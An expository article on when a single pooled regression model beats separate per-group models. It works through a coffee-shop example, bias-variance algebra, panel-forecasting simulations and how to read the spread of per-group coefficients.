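# Pooling data across heterogeneous groups: when one global model beats separate models, and what the spread of per-group coefficients shows

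## One model for all groups, or one for each

Data often comes in groups. A retail chain has weekly sales for each shop, a hydrologist has daily flow for each of several hundred river basins, and an investor has a series of returns for each stock. Anyone using such data to predict an outcome, or to measure how strongly the outcome responds to some input, has to decide what the groups should have in common. A pooled model is a single model fitted to the data of all groups together, while separate models are each fitted to one group's data. Partial pooling lies in between and pulls each group's estimate part of the way towards a shared one. The pooled model uses more observations, but it is wrong for any group that departs from the shared pattern. A separate model can match its group's pattern if the group has enough data to estimate it.

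### Three shops

Suppose three shops sell the same coffee, and each charges €3, €4 and €5 for one week each. The sales below, in packets, are invented, so the true slopes are known and the estimates can be compared with them.

| Shop | Sold at €3 | Sold at €4 | Sold at €5 | True slope | Separate | Pooled | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 62 | 57 | −8 | −4 | −10 | −7 |
| B | 91 | 77 | 69 | −10 | −11 | −10 | −10.5 |
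| C | 116 | 101 | 86 | −12 | −15 | −10 | −12.5 |

The slope is a regression coefficient, the change in the outcome associated with a one-unit increase in the input. A slope of −10 means ten fewer packets sold a week for each extra euro. Least squares, the usual way to fit the line, picks the straight line with the smallest sum of squared gaps between observed and fitted sales. With three evenly spaced prices, the least-squares slope for one shop is sales at €5 minus sales at €3, divided by two. Noise is the weekly variation in sales caused by anything other than price, such as weather, a football match or luck. Here it has variance σ² = 16, so sales in a typical week are about four packets off the true line.

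The separate fits give the shops slopes of −4, −11 and −15, a much wider range than the true one. A single line through all nine observations has slope −10. The last column shows each separate slope moved halfway to −10. The average squared error of the slopes is 8.7 for the separate fits, 2.7 for the pooled fit and 0.5 for the halfway estimates. These exact figures are specific to this example, since the pooled slope is −10 only because the noise happens to cancel across the shops, and halfway is an arbitrary distance. A sensible distance depends on the data. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) states formally that pooling is most likely to help a group whose own estimate is noisy and whose true value lies close to the centre.

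Bekci, Jasin and Uichanco (2026), in *Borrowing Strength Across Stores*, estimated how customers choose between products in several hundred stores of a European clothing retailer. They ranked products by predicted revenue and measured the top-ranked products' share of actual revenue in held-out data. Partial pooling beat separate models by 2.6 percentage points on average and the pooled model by 3.1, and it beat each of them in more than 80% of the combinations of product category, store and week. The separate and pooled models scored within about half a point of each other, which suggests that noise in the separate models hurt the rankings about as much as ignoring real differences between stores did in the pooled model.

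### Bias, variance and noise

Tibshirani and Wasserman (2015), in *Modeling Basics*, a set of course notes, split the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected squared error = σ² + bias² + variance

The first part of the error is irreducible, because even predictions from the true line would miss by that week's noise. The other two parts describe what would happen if we collected fresh data and refitted the model many times. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average of the resulting predictions. Variance measures how far the predictions scatter around that average.

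For simplicity, we treat each shop's sales level at €4 as known and predict sales at €5, so an error of one in the slope is an error of one packet. Shop A's separate slope has no bias. Its sampling variance v, the variance of the estimate around the true value, is σ² divided by the sum of squared distances of the prices from their mean, or 16/2 = 8. The expected squared error is the sum of the noise variance, the squared bias and the sampling variance, which is 16 + 0 + 8 = 24. The pooled slope uses three times as many weeks, so its variance is only 8/3, or about 2.7. But its expected value is −10, while shop A's true slope is −8, which adds a squared bias of 4 and brings the total to 22.7. For shop B, whose slope equals the average, the total is 18.7. Most of each total is noise that no method can remove, which is why a large improvement in a coefficient often looks modest in a forecast.

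More data per shop favors separate slopes when the true slopes differ. If every shop repeated its three prices a hundred times, the variance of a separate slope would fall from 8 to 0.08, while the pooled slope would still have a squared bias of 4 at shops A and C. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2026), in *Forecasting with panel data*, prove the general version for linear models. With n observations per group, the error from separate estimation shrinks in proportion to 1/n and does not depend on how much the groups differ. The error from ignoring differences remains, however many groups and observations there are. Its size depends on the true heterogeneity τ², the variance between groups of their true coefficients (a matrix Ω when there are several coefficients). The two methods break even when these errors are equal. If the groups do not differ at all, pooling reduces error without adding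 bias. For N such groups, each with only a mean to estimate and a noise variance of 1, Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, give an expected squared error of 1/n for separate means and 1/(Nn) for the pooled one.

Bias depends on what is being estimated. The pooled slope of −10 is an unbiased estimate of the three shops' average slope, but it is off by two for shop A and by two in the other direction for shop C. *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) shows that when a pooled coefficient is a weighted average of group effects, its bias is generally non-zero for each group and does not shrink with more data. The bias can be zero for a particular group if the groups above and below it cancel, as A and C do for shop B. If the third shop had a different slope, the pooled estimate would be biased for B too.

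### What can differ between groups

A standard model for N groups with n observations each is

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + βᵢxᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

where i numbers the group and t the observation, y is the outcome (sales), x the input (price) and ε the noise. With more inputs, each group has k coefficients. Written this way, there are four places for a difference to sit, and Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Panel Data Forecasting*, stress that the type of heterogeneity matters for forecast accuracy as well as its size.

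Groups can differ in their intercepts αᵢ, the general level of the outcome. For example, shop C sells far more coffee than shop A at each of the three prices. Groups can also differ in their slopes βᵢ. *Conjugating Variational Inference for Large Mixed Multinomial Logit Models and Consumer Choice* (2026) analyses pasta sales and finds that price is the observed input whose effect varies most from store to store. For one product, customers of a smaller store were less sensitive to price than customers of a larger one, possibly because the larger store offered more substitutes.

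Noise levels can differ too. A kiosk beside a stadium may have very uneven sales but respond to price in the same way as other shops. The uneven sales make the kiosk's separate estimate less reliable, but they don't make a shared slope wrong. The inputs can also have different distributions, as when one shop charges €3 to €5 and another €6 to €8. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, use the standard term covariate shift for a difference in the distribution of inputs, and model shift for a difference in the relation from input to outcome. In their linear setting, combining two datasets adds no bias when the coefficients agree, even if the inputs differ. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, explain more generally that a common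 regression model assumes a shared relation but doesn't require identical inputs.

Differences in intercept are the easiest to handle. The fully pooled line has a single intercept, so at €4 it predicts about 80 packets for every shop, although shop A sold 62 and shop C sold 101. A model with what economists call fixed effects gives each group its own intercept but keeps one slope for all. Subtracting each group's mean from its outcomes and inputs and then fitting one line to what is left gives the same slope.

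A separate intercept for each shop can correct the slope as well as the level. Suppose shop B had charged €1 more than in the table every week, and shop C €2 more, with the same sales. A single line through all nine points would then slope upwards, at about +4.9 packets per euro, because the more expensive shops also sell more. With an intercept for each shop, the slope is −10 again.

Fixed effects do not, however, account for differences in slope. Subtracting each group's mean removes αᵢ from the equation but leaves βᵢ unchanged, as the lecture notes *Within (Fixed Effects) Estimator and Heterogeneous Coefficients* show. Shops A and C therefore get the wrong slope from a fixed-effects model, as they did from the pooled one. In simulations, Pesaran and colleagues find that fixed-effects forecasts do relatively well when only the intercepts vary, but that empirical Bayes (a form of partial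 pooling) and combinations of forecasts do better when slopes vary too.

Many forecasters standardise each group by also dividing by its standard deviation. This changes the units of the slopes. With one input, each group's slope becomes the correlation between its input and outcome, and there is generally no reason for correlations to be equal across groups. A shop whose sales rose with price would still have the opposite sign to its neighbours. In the coffee example the rescaled slopes are nearly equal, all close to −1, but only because price accounts for almost all the movement in three weeks of sales. Converting a pooled slope back into packets then gives roughly −4, −11 and −15, which are the noisy separate estimates again, because the conversion uses each group's own standard deviation.

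### What the model is for

Whether a difference between groups matters depends on what the estimate is for. The chain might want to predict next month's sales in shops A, B and C, forecast sales in a fourth shop that has not opened yet, or find out how raising prices by one euro everywhere would affect sales in the average shop.

For known groups, any of the models can be used, and the aim is a small prediction error. But a model with a small average error can still predict badly for a particular group. When Pesaran and colleagues forecast 187 components of US consumer price inflation, the pooled model was the most accurate of their methods for 20% of the series and the least accurate for 40%. A retail chain that cares most about the shop with the largest error may reasonably choose a different model from a chain that cares about the total error across shops.

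Separate models cannot make predictions for a new group, since there are no data to fit one, and fixed effects supply a slope but no intercept. Gelman (2005), in *Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling*, compares the approaches using measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 houses in the 85 counties of Minnesota. When Gelman left out one house at a time and predicted its log radon level from the rest, the typical error was 0.84 for complete pooling, 0.86 for separate county estimates and 0.79 for partial pooling. When Gelman left out whole counties and predicted their means, the error was 0.50 for complete pooling and 0.40 for partial pooling, and separate estimates were impossible. The gain in the second test probably comes from the uranium content of the county's soil, which the partially pooled model uses to predict the county's level and which the completely pooled model, as Gelman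 writes it, leaves out. It cannot come from pulling a county's own estimate towards the centre, because a left-out county has no data.

When the target is the average effect across groups, noise in the separate slopes matters much less because it largely averages out. The plain mean of the separate slopes, which economists call the mean group estimator, is −10 for slopes of −4, −11 and −15. The pooled slope is a weighted average that gives more weight to groups whose inputs vary more. If shop C had tried €2, €4 and €6 while the others kept to their old prices, it would get two thirds of the weight, and the pooled slope would centre on −11 even though the average shop's slope is −10.

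This weighting is harmless when the weights are unrelated to the slopes, but otherwise the result can be badly off. *Within (Fixed Effects) Estimator and Heterogeneous Coefficients* gives an example with a true average slope of 0.5 in which the fixed-effects estimate turns negative, even with unlimited groups, if the groups' slopes are linked strongly enough to how their inputs change over time. The mean group estimator avoids this problem, but according to *Estimation of Average Effects in Short T Heterogeneous Panels* (2023), it needs more observations than coefficients in each group for the average to be estimable in the regular way. So an analyst may be right to use the pooled model for forecasting and the separate fits for the average effect, even on the same data.

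### The same choice under other names

Economists call repeated observations on many units a panel. A panel is homogeneous if its units share the same coefficients and heterogeneous if they do not. Statisticians often speak of fixed and random effects, but authors define these terms differently. Gelman and Hill avoid both terms in *Data Analysis Using Regression and Multilevel/Hierarchical Models*. They treat fixed effects as special cases in which the between-group variance is set to zero or infinity. All groups share one value when the variance is zero, and no group's estimate is pulled towards the others when it is infinite.

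In forecasting, each group is usually a time series. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2021), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, call a method local if it fits a function to each series and global if it fits one function to all of them. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) equates local models with no pooling and global models with full pooling. Most forecasting studies now include at least one global model for comparison, according to *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025). *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) describes a global model as the time-series equivalent of a pooled regression, applied to one series at a time, so it does not forecast all the series jointly from one another.

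| Choice | Econometrics | Forecasting | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all groups | pooled estimation | global model, cross-learning | data pooling |
| One model per group | individual estimation | local models | independent task learning |
| Something between | empirical Bayes, random coefficients | partial pooling | multi-task learning with a penalty on differences |

Multi-task learning trains all tasks together to improve every one of them, while transfer learning, as *Multi-Task Learning Based on Support Vector Machines and Twin Support Vector Machines* (2025) explains, uses one or more source tasks to improve a single target task. If the added data make predictions for the target worse, the result is called negative transfer. A manager who runs only shop A and adds the records of B and C through the pooled model above is doing transfer learning. The added records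 lower the expected error for shop A from 24 to 22.7, so the transfer is positive, but the larger gain at shop B doesn't help this manager.

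## When the pooled model has the smaller error

In the coffee example, the pooled slope had a smaller expected error than the separate slopes even though the shops' true slopes differed. Whether pooling helps depends on the true heterogeneity τ² and the sampling variance v of a separate estimate. If the groups differ only in their slopes, a little algebra gives the exact condition.

### The break-even point

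Suppose each of N groups has n observations, the same noise variance σ² and the same regressor variance s² (the mean squared distance of the regressor from its group mean). Each group keeps its own intercept, so only the slope is in question, and the noise is independent across groups and over time. The least-squares slope for one group is unbiased, so its expected squared error equals its variance:

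v = σ²/(n s²)

Noisier outcomes raise v, while longer records and more varied inputs lower it.

Since the groups have equal weight, the pooled slope is the plain average of the separate slopes. It misses group i's true slope partly because that slope differs from the average true slope, and partly because some noise survives the averaging. The surviving noise has variance v/N. The squared gap between a group's slope and the average of all N slopes has expected value τ²(1 − 1/N), slightly less than τ² because the group's own slope is part of that average. The average squared errors are therefore

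separate: v

pooled: τ²(1 − 1/N) + v/N

and the pooled error minus the separate error is (τ² − v)(1 − 1/N). With two or more groups, the last factor is positive. Pooling has the smaller error exactly when τ² is below v, and the break-even point is τ² = v.

The coffee shops' true slopes of −8, −10 and −12 have a variance of 4 (dividing by N − 1), and v was 8. The pooled model therefore has an average expected squared error of 5.3, compared with 8 for the separate models. If every shop had charged each price for two weeks instead of one, v would have been 4 and the two methods would have had the same error.

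For a larger example, take σ = s = 1, a standard deviation between groups of τ = 0.15, and N = 50.

| Observations per group | Separate error | Pooled squared bias | Pooled variance | Pooled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.024 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.022 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 44 | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.0005 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.0002 | 0.022 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.022 | 0.00005 | 0.022 |

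Pooled and separate models have equal error in their slopes when 1/n = 0.0225, or about n = 44 observations per group. With 20 observations per group, pooling cuts this error by more than half, but with 100, pooling more than doubles it.

The condition does not depend on the average slope. If the average slope were 0.2 in this example and the slopes followed a normal distribution, about one group in eleven would have a negative true slope, but pooling would still have the smaller average error at n = 20. True differences in sign between groups therefore do not by themselves rule out a pooled model, although anyone who has to act on a single group's slope may care more about its sign than about the squared error.

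As with the coffee shops, the gain from pooling is proportionally much smaller in a forecast. At n = 20, for an input one standard deviation from its group mean, the expected squared forecast error is 1.100 with separate slopes and 1.073 with the pooled slope, a reduction of about 2%. Both errors include 1 for noise and 0.05 for error in the group's intercept.

### More groups, or more data per group

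Adding groups drives the pooled variance v/N towards zero but does not remove the bias. At n = 20, the pooled error in the example is 0.036 with two groups, 0.025 with ten and 0.023 with fifty, and it cannot fall below 0.0225. With fifty groups, the analyst knows the average slope almost exactly, but most groups' own slopes still differ from it.

The number of groups, N, affects the size of the gain or loss from pooling, but not which method has the smaller error, because that depends only on the sign of τ² − v. Past the break-even point, adding groups increases the pooled error. At n = 100, it rises from 0.016 with two groups to 0.022 with fifty, because each group's share of the average falls from a half to a fiftieth.

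More observations per group reduce v but not τ², so if the groups differ at all, separate models have the smaller error once n exceeds σ²/(s²τ²). Reaching that threshold can take a long time when the groups are similar, since halving τ from 0.15 to 0.075 raises it from 44 observations per group to 178. The argument also assumes that each group's coefficients stay the same as more data are collected. If a shop's customers have changed over ten years, data from the early weeks bias its separate model too.

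Kutta, Schumann and Dette (2025), in *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy*, make the same comparison without assuming that the slopes are random draws from some distribution. They break the difference between the two forecast errors into three parts: the variance of the separate models, of order 1/n; the squared bias of the pooled model; and the variance of the pooled model, of order 1/(Nn). The third part is negligible when there are many groups, so the choice is close only when the squared bias is also of order 1/n, which happens when the slopes differ by roughly 1/√n. Pooling clearly has the smaller error when the slopes differ by much less than this, and the larger error when they differ by much more.

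Whether pooling reduces error is a different question from whether the slopes are equal, which econometricians have traditionally tested before pooling. Kutta and colleagues argue that with many groups such tests detect even minor differences, and so lead analysts not to pool where pooling would help. In the worked example, an analyst with 50 groups, 20 observations in each and a known noise variance, using a standard chi-squared test at the 5% level, would reject equal slopes about six times in ten. With 500 groups, the analyst would reject almost every time. Yet pooling more than halves the error in both cases.

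The rate v/N for the pooled variance depends on the noise being independent across groups. Suppose all the shops change their prices in the same weeks, and a heatwave lowers coffee sales everywhere. If the noise in any two groups has correlation ρ, the variance of the pooled slope tends to ρv, not zero, as groups are added, and the condition for pooling becomes τ² < (1 − ρ)v. A correlation of 0.5 lowers the crossing point in the example from 44 observations to 22. Kutta and colleagues allow correlated noise, but only if the correlation falls quickly with the distance between groups, which keeps the pooled variance at order 1/(Nn).

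Dependence over time has the opposite effect, because a long daily record can contain much less information about a slope than the same number of independent observations. If the input and the noise each have an autocorrelation of 0.5 from one period to the next, v is about two thirds higher than the formula gives, and the crossing rises to about 74 observations.

A similar threshold exists outside linear regression. *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) studies groups whose data stay on separate devices or in separate institutions, for a class of smooth losses that includes logistic regression. It measures heterogeneity by the squared distance between the groups' best parameters and a common centre. For groups of similar size, one global model achieves the best possible worst-case error rate when this squared distance is below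 the order of 1/n, and training a separate model on each group's data achieves it above that order, so one of the two is always optimal up to a constant factor.

The constant factor matters in practice, as Chen and colleagues warn. At the break-even point of the one-slope example, the pooled and separate slopes have the same expected error. With many groups, moving each separate slope halfway to the pooled one would halve that error. All three estimates are equally good under a theorem that ignores constant factors.

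### Several coefficients

With k coefficients, the errors of individual coefficients are hard to add up, because the inputs may have different units and may move together. It is easier to compare errors in the prediction. In a 2022 version of their paper, Pesaran and colleagues give the expected squared forecast error for a new observation with inputs x, assuming that the inputs are unrelated both to the noise and to the differences in coefficients:

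separate: σ² + σ² x′Q⁻¹x/n

pooled: σ² + x′Ωx + a term of order 1/N

Here x is a column of k numbers, x′ is the same numbers in a row, and Q is the k × k matrix of average products of the inputs in the group's own data.

If the new observation resembles the old ones, x′Q⁻¹x averages about k. Estimation error therefore adds about kσ²/n to the mean squared prediction error of separate models, or σ²/n for each coefficient. The increase is larger when records are short. For normally distributed inputs with mean zero, it is exactly kσ²/(n − k − 1), which for five coefficients and 20 observations is 0.36σ² instead of 0.25σ².

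Pooling adds x′Ωx to the expected squared error of a prediction. This term is the variance across groups of x′(βᵢ − β), the gap between a prediction from the group's true coefficients and one from the average coefficients. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance one, and every coefficient has the same variance τ² across groups, the gap has an average variance of kτ². The error of the separate models is also proportional to k, so k cancels and the break-even point is τ² = σ²/n, as it was with one slope.

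Often only some coefficients differ between groups. If one in five varies, pooling adds τ² to the error and removes about 5σ²/n. With τ = 0.15, the group size above which separate models have the smaller error rises from 44 observations to about 222. An analyst who knew which coefficient varied could do better than either full pooling or fully separate models by estimating only that one separately. Differences can also offset each other. If price cuts and advertising usually happen together, and shops that respond more strongly to one respond more weakly to the other, the shops' sales forecasts may differ less than their coefficients do.

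When a group has fewer observations than coefficients, least squares has infinitely many solutions that fit its data perfectly. Cheng, Chadha and Duchi (2021), in *Federated Asymptotics*, analyse the one closest to the pooled model. With many groups, and uncorrelated inputs of variance one, its squared bias is r²(1 − 1/γ) and its variance is σ²/(γ − 1). Here γ is the number of coefficients per observation, r² is the squared distance of the group's true coefficients from the centre, and σ² is the noise variance. The pooled model's error is r². With γ = 2, fitting the group's own data halves the squared bias but adds a variance of σ², so it gives the smaller error only if r² is above 2σ².

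A fully separate model can't start from the pooled coefficients. It usually takes the perfect fit whose coefficients are closest to zero, so r² in the bias formula becomes the squared length of the group's whole coefficient vector. When data are this scarce, separate models are therefore also biased, and their bias can easily be larger than the pooled model's.

### The forecast error term by term

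Real groups differ in their noise and inputs as well as their coefficients. Forecasting models also often use last period's outcome as a predictor, which links the predictors to past noise. The 2026 version of the paper by Pesaran and colleagues covers these cases. Below, w denotes the predictors with a leading 1 for the intercept, Wᵢ is the table of past values of w in group i, εᵢ is the group's past noise, and ηᵢ is the difference between the group's coefficients and the average ones.

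Proposition 1 gives the average squared forecast error of the separate models as

average squared noise in the forecast period + h/n + a remainder of order 1/√N

The remainder reflects the luck of having a finite number of groups. The cost of estimation is h/n, where h is the average over groups of

E[w′Qᵢ⁻¹ (Wᵢ′εᵢεᵢ′Wᵢ/n) Qᵢ⁻¹w]

In this expression, Wᵢ′εᵢ measures how far the past noise lined up with the predictors by chance. Multiplying this by Qᵢ⁻¹ gives the errors in the coefficients, and multiplying those by w gives the error they cause in the forecast. The product is squared because the forecast error is squared. The coefficient differences ηᵢ do not appear in the expression, even if they are related to the inputs.

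With one predictor that is unrelated to the noise, h simplifies to

h = average of σᵢ² + average of σᵢ² E[(new x − mean x)²/sᵢ²]

where the mean and the variance sᵢ² come from the group's own past data. The first part is the cost of estimating the level and the second is the cost of estimating the slope. A least-squares line always passes through the point of means, so an error in the slope tilts the line around that point. The tilt does no harm at the mean, and its squared effect grows with the square of the distance.

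In the coffee example, estimation error adds 5.3 to the expected squared error of a separate forecast at €4, the mean price. It adds 13.3 at €5 and 37.3 at €6, a price that no shop has tried. The earlier figure of 8 at €5 treated the sales level at €4 as known. A retailer who plans an unusual price therefore has more to gain from the other shops' data than one who keeps the current price, if the shops' slopes are similar.

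Proposition 2 replaces h/n with Δ, the cost of ignoring differences between groups:

average squared noise in the forecast period + Δ + a remainder of order 1/√N

Δ = average of E(w′ηᵢηᵢ′w) − q̄′Q̄⁻¹q̄

The first part of Δ, the counterpart of x′Ωx, is the average squared gap between a forecast from the group's own coefficients and one from the average coefficients. In the second part, Q̄ is the average of the groups' Q matrices, and q̄ measures how strongly the coefficient differences are related to the groups' predictors, with zero meaning no relation. When they are related, pooled least squares moves away from the average coefficients towards the shared coefficients that predict best, and the second part subtracts the resulting reduction in error.

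The credit can never exceed the first part. In their proof, Pesaran and colleagues regress the groups' deviations w′ηᵢ on the predictors, using all groups together, and show that Δ is the limit of the mean squared residual, so it cannot be negative. Δ measures the part of the differences between groups that no shared line can fit.

With many groups, the pooled error exceeds the separate error by the proportion

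(Δ − h/n)/(σ̄² + h/n)

where σ̄² is the average noise variance. This is the one-slope condition in general form, with Δ in the place of τ² and h/n in the place of v. Noisier outcomes favour pooling, because h rises with the noise variance and Δ need not. Monthly stock returns are an extreme case. The 2022 version of the paper covers more than 23,000 firms, and for many of them the predictors explain less than 1% of the variation in returns. Pooled forecasts were more accurate than separate ones there, as one would expect when estimation error dwarfs any bias.

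Predictor values far from the mean can favour either pooling or separate models. If only the intercepts differ between groups, the bias of a fully pooled model is the same at every value of x, while the error from estimating separate slopes grows with distance from the mean. Pooling is then more likely to have the smaller error for unusual inputs. If the slopes differ as well, the bias also grows with distance, and if the differences are large enough, it grows faster than the estimation error.

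### Simulated forecasts

Pesaran and colleagues tested these predictions on simulated data with 100 groups and 20, 50 or 100 observations per group. In each group, the outcome depended on an intercept, its own previous value and one other predictor. The noise was skewed, and its variance differed between groups. The predictors explained about 60% of the variation in the outcome. Each design had 10,000 replications.

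In the mildest design only the intercepts varied, with a variance of 0.5. In the moderate design the coefficient on the previous outcome also varied, over a range 0.5 wide, and the coefficient on the other predictor had a variance of 0.1. The strong design doubled all three figures. The table shows the average squared error of the pooled forecasts divided by that of the separate forecasts, so values below one favour pooling. It covers the case where the coefficients are unrelated to the predictor.

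| What differs between groups | Predictors in the forecast period | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepts only | at their mean | 0.864 | 0.985 | 1.010 |
| Intercepts, moderate slope differences | at their mean | 0.860 | 0.981 | 1.006 |
| Intercepts, strong slope differences | at their mean | 0.819 | 0.964 | 0.994 |
| Intercepts only | one standard deviation away | 0.744 | 0.997 | 1.065 |
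| Intercepts, moderate slope differences | one standard deviation away | 0.867 | 1.163 | 1.243 |
| Intercepts, strong slope differences | one standard deviation away | 1.049 | 1.455 | 1.572 |

In every row, the pooled model's error rises relative to that of the separate models as the records get longer. The lower half of the table also shows that pooling does worse when slopes differ. When only the intercepts differ, pooling cuts the error by about a quarter at n = 20 and makes roughly no difference at n = 50. With strong slope differences, the pooled model already has the larger error at n = 20, and at n = 100 its error is 57% higher. Giving the coefficient on the other predictor a correlation of 0.5 with that predictor raised the ratios in the lower half by only 0.02 to 0.04. The number of groups also made little difference, which agrees with the algebra.

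In the row where only the intercepts differ and the predictors are one standard deviation away, the pooled model's losses come from forcing the groups to share an intercept. With fixed effects, which give each group its own intercept, the ratios were 0.752, 0.928 and 0.972, so sharing slopes still reduced error even at n = 100. Separate intercepts were not enough when the slopes differed strongly, and the fixed-effects ratios there ranged from 1.388 to 1.540.

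The fully pooled model does well when the predictors are at their mean, even with strong differences between groups, probably because it uses the previous outcome. A group with a high usual level also has a high previous outcome, so a pooled model can pick up much of the level without a separate intercept. This result may not carry over to other data. In the house-price application, the pooled model had an 8% advantage on average but a 16% disadvantage when the predictors were near their mean.

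Older comparisons mostly favoured pooling. Akgun, Pirotte and Urga (2021), in *Heterogeneity and Cross-Sectional Dependence in Panels*, list seven such studies and note that some of the researchers attributed the result to short series and small differences between groups. Under those conditions τ² is below v, so the studies provide little evidence about long series or very different groups. Akgun and colleagues ran simulations with larger differences than earlier work had usually considered and with shocks common to all groups. They found that estimators with separate slopes did better even in small samples. They were estimating the average slope, though, so the finding doesn't carry over to forecasts for individual groups.

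### Average gains and individual losses

The break-even condition concerns the average over groups, but whether pooling helps a single group depends on how far that group's slope is from the average true slope, β̄. In the one-slope setting, the pooled slope has a squared error of (βᵢ − β̄)² + v/N for group i, and the separate slope has a squared error of v. Pooling therefore helps group i only if (βᵢ − β̄)² is below v(1 − 1/N).

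With 50 groups, τ = 0.15 and n = 20, the errors are as follows.

| Distance of the group's slope from the average | Separate error | Pooled error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.001 |
| 0.15 (one standard deviation) | 0.050 | 0.024 |
| 0.30 (two standard deviations) | 0.050 | 0.091 |

Pooling helps a group only if its slope is within about 0.22 of the pooled slope. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, about seven of the 50 groups fall outside that range and would be better off with separate models, even though pooling cuts the average error by more than half.

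Pooling can raise the average error and still help many or even most of the groups. At n = 100, the pooled error is on average more than twice the separate error, yet about half of the groups still do better with the pooled slope because their own slopes are close to the average. A few groups with slopes far from the average account for most of the added error. When the two models have the same average error, roughly two thirds of the groups gain from pooling, and the others lose more per group than those groups gain.

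When groups differ in noise or scale, pooling can lower the average error even if it does worse than separate models for most groups. In the inflation data of Pesaran and colleagues, pooling lowered the average squared error by 12% but beat the separate model for only 44% of the series, presumably because large gains on a few volatile series dominated the average.

The average error only weakly limits the error of any one group. As Chen and colleagues point out, with groups of equal size a single group's error can in principle be N times the average. Their result for individual groups therefore needs a stronger assumption than their result for the average, namely that every group, not just the typical one, lies within a given distance of the centre. When groups have records of different lengths, v also differs between them, so a shop with 20 weeks of data may gain from a pooled slope while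 a shop with 100 weeks, equally far from the average, loses.

Losses in individual groups matter less to a forecaster who needs only a total. *Nowcasting and aggregation* (Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues, 2025) estimates current GDP growth in the euro area from data on 19 countries. The heterogeneity bias in that estimate is a weighted sum of the countries' signed biases, so an overestimate for one country can offset an underestimate for another.

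Summing forecasts across groups cancels some of the noise in the separate estimates as well as some of the pooled model's error, so cancellation alone does not make pooling the better choice for totals. In the one-slope setting with equal weights and inputs unrelated to the slopes, both errors shrink and the break-even point remains τ² = v. If every group has the same input, the two methods forecast the same total. Pooling does worse than this if the groups with steeper slopes also tend to have higher inputs in the forecast period, because the groups' errors then have the same sign and add up instead of cancelling.

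## Reading the spread of per-group coefficients

The break-even condition compares τ² with v, but analysts never see the true coefficients whose variance is τ². They see the estimates from separate models, which differ from group to group partly because the true coefficients differ and partly because every estimate contains sampling error. If the errors are independent of the true coefficients and of each other, the two variances add up:

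observed spread = τ² + average v

In the earlier example with 20 observations per group, σ = s = 1 and τ = 0.15, the true slopes have a variance of 0.0225 and v is 0.05. The estimated slopes therefore have an expected variance of 0.0725, or a standard deviation of 0.27, nearly twice the true 0.15. If every group had the same slope, the estimates would still have a standard deviation of 0.22. The box of a boxplot, which covers the middle half of the groups, would be about 0.36 wide with the true differences and 0.30 without them, and few readers could tell the two plots apart. Differences in sign are no clearer, since nearly one group in five would have a negative estimate even if every group had a true slope of 0.2.

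The observed spread also depends on how much data each group has. In the table, τ is 0.15 throughout.

| Observations per group | Sampling variance v | Observed spread | Standard deviation of the estimates | Share of the spread due to true differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.123 | 0.35 | 18% |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.073 | 0.27 | 31% |
| 44 | 0.023 | 0.045 | 0.21 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.033 | 0.18 | 69% |
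| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 0.16 | 90% |

Pooling helps most in the top row, which has the widest spread. Pooled and separate models have the same average error when τ² = v, which is when the observed variance of the estimates is twice their average sampling variance. Pooling therefore has the smaller average error as long as the standard deviation of the estimates in a boxplot is less than about 1.4 times a typical standard error.

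### Subtracting the noise

To estimate τ², an analyst fits each group separately and records the slope bᵢ and its standard error. The squared standard error is an estimate v̂ᵢ of the sampling variance. Then

τ̂² = Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²/(N − 1) − Σv̂ᵢ/N

where b̄ is the plain mean of the slopes. In the example, a typical result is 0.0725 − 0.05 = 0.0225.

De Chaisemartin and Deeb (2024), in *Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites, in multi-site randomized experiments*, describe this subtraction as standard in several fields, including meta-analysis and research on teachers' effects on pupils. They apply it to a randomised experiment with job seekers at about 200 French employment offices. Intensive counselling by the public employment service raised employment after six months by 2.4 percentage points on average. After the correction for noise, the effects still had a standard deviation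 of 9.2 points across offices. The corrected variance was 0.0084 with a standard error of 0.0037, which gives an approximate 95% interval of 3 to 13 points for the standard deviation.

The estimate τ̂² can be negative because the observed spread varies by chance. With 50 groups and 20 observations in each, this happens in about one dataset in twenty even though τ is 0.15, and with only ten groups it happens more than a quarter of the time. The usual convention, which *The impact of a Hausman pretest, applied to panel data* (2014) attributes to Maddala and Mount, is to replace a negative estimate with zero. This zero means that noise could account for the whole spread, but the groups may still differ.

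An interval for τ² is therefore more informative than the estimate alone. If the slopes are normally distributed and the v's are equal and known, an estimate of 0.0225 from 50 groups has a 95% interval from 0.0006 to 0.063. The estimate is below the break-even value of 0.05, which favours pooling, but the interval also includes values above 0.05, where separate models would be better. With the same estimate from 500 groups, the interval would end well below 0.05, and the analyst could pool with confidence.

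The estimate of τ² can be far off when N is very small, as it is with the three coffee shops. Their estimated slopes of −4, −11 and −15 have a variance of 31. Subtracting the true v of 8 leaves an estimate of 23, almost six times the true τ² of 4. An analyst who relied on this estimate would choose separate slopes, although the pooled slope had the smaller error.

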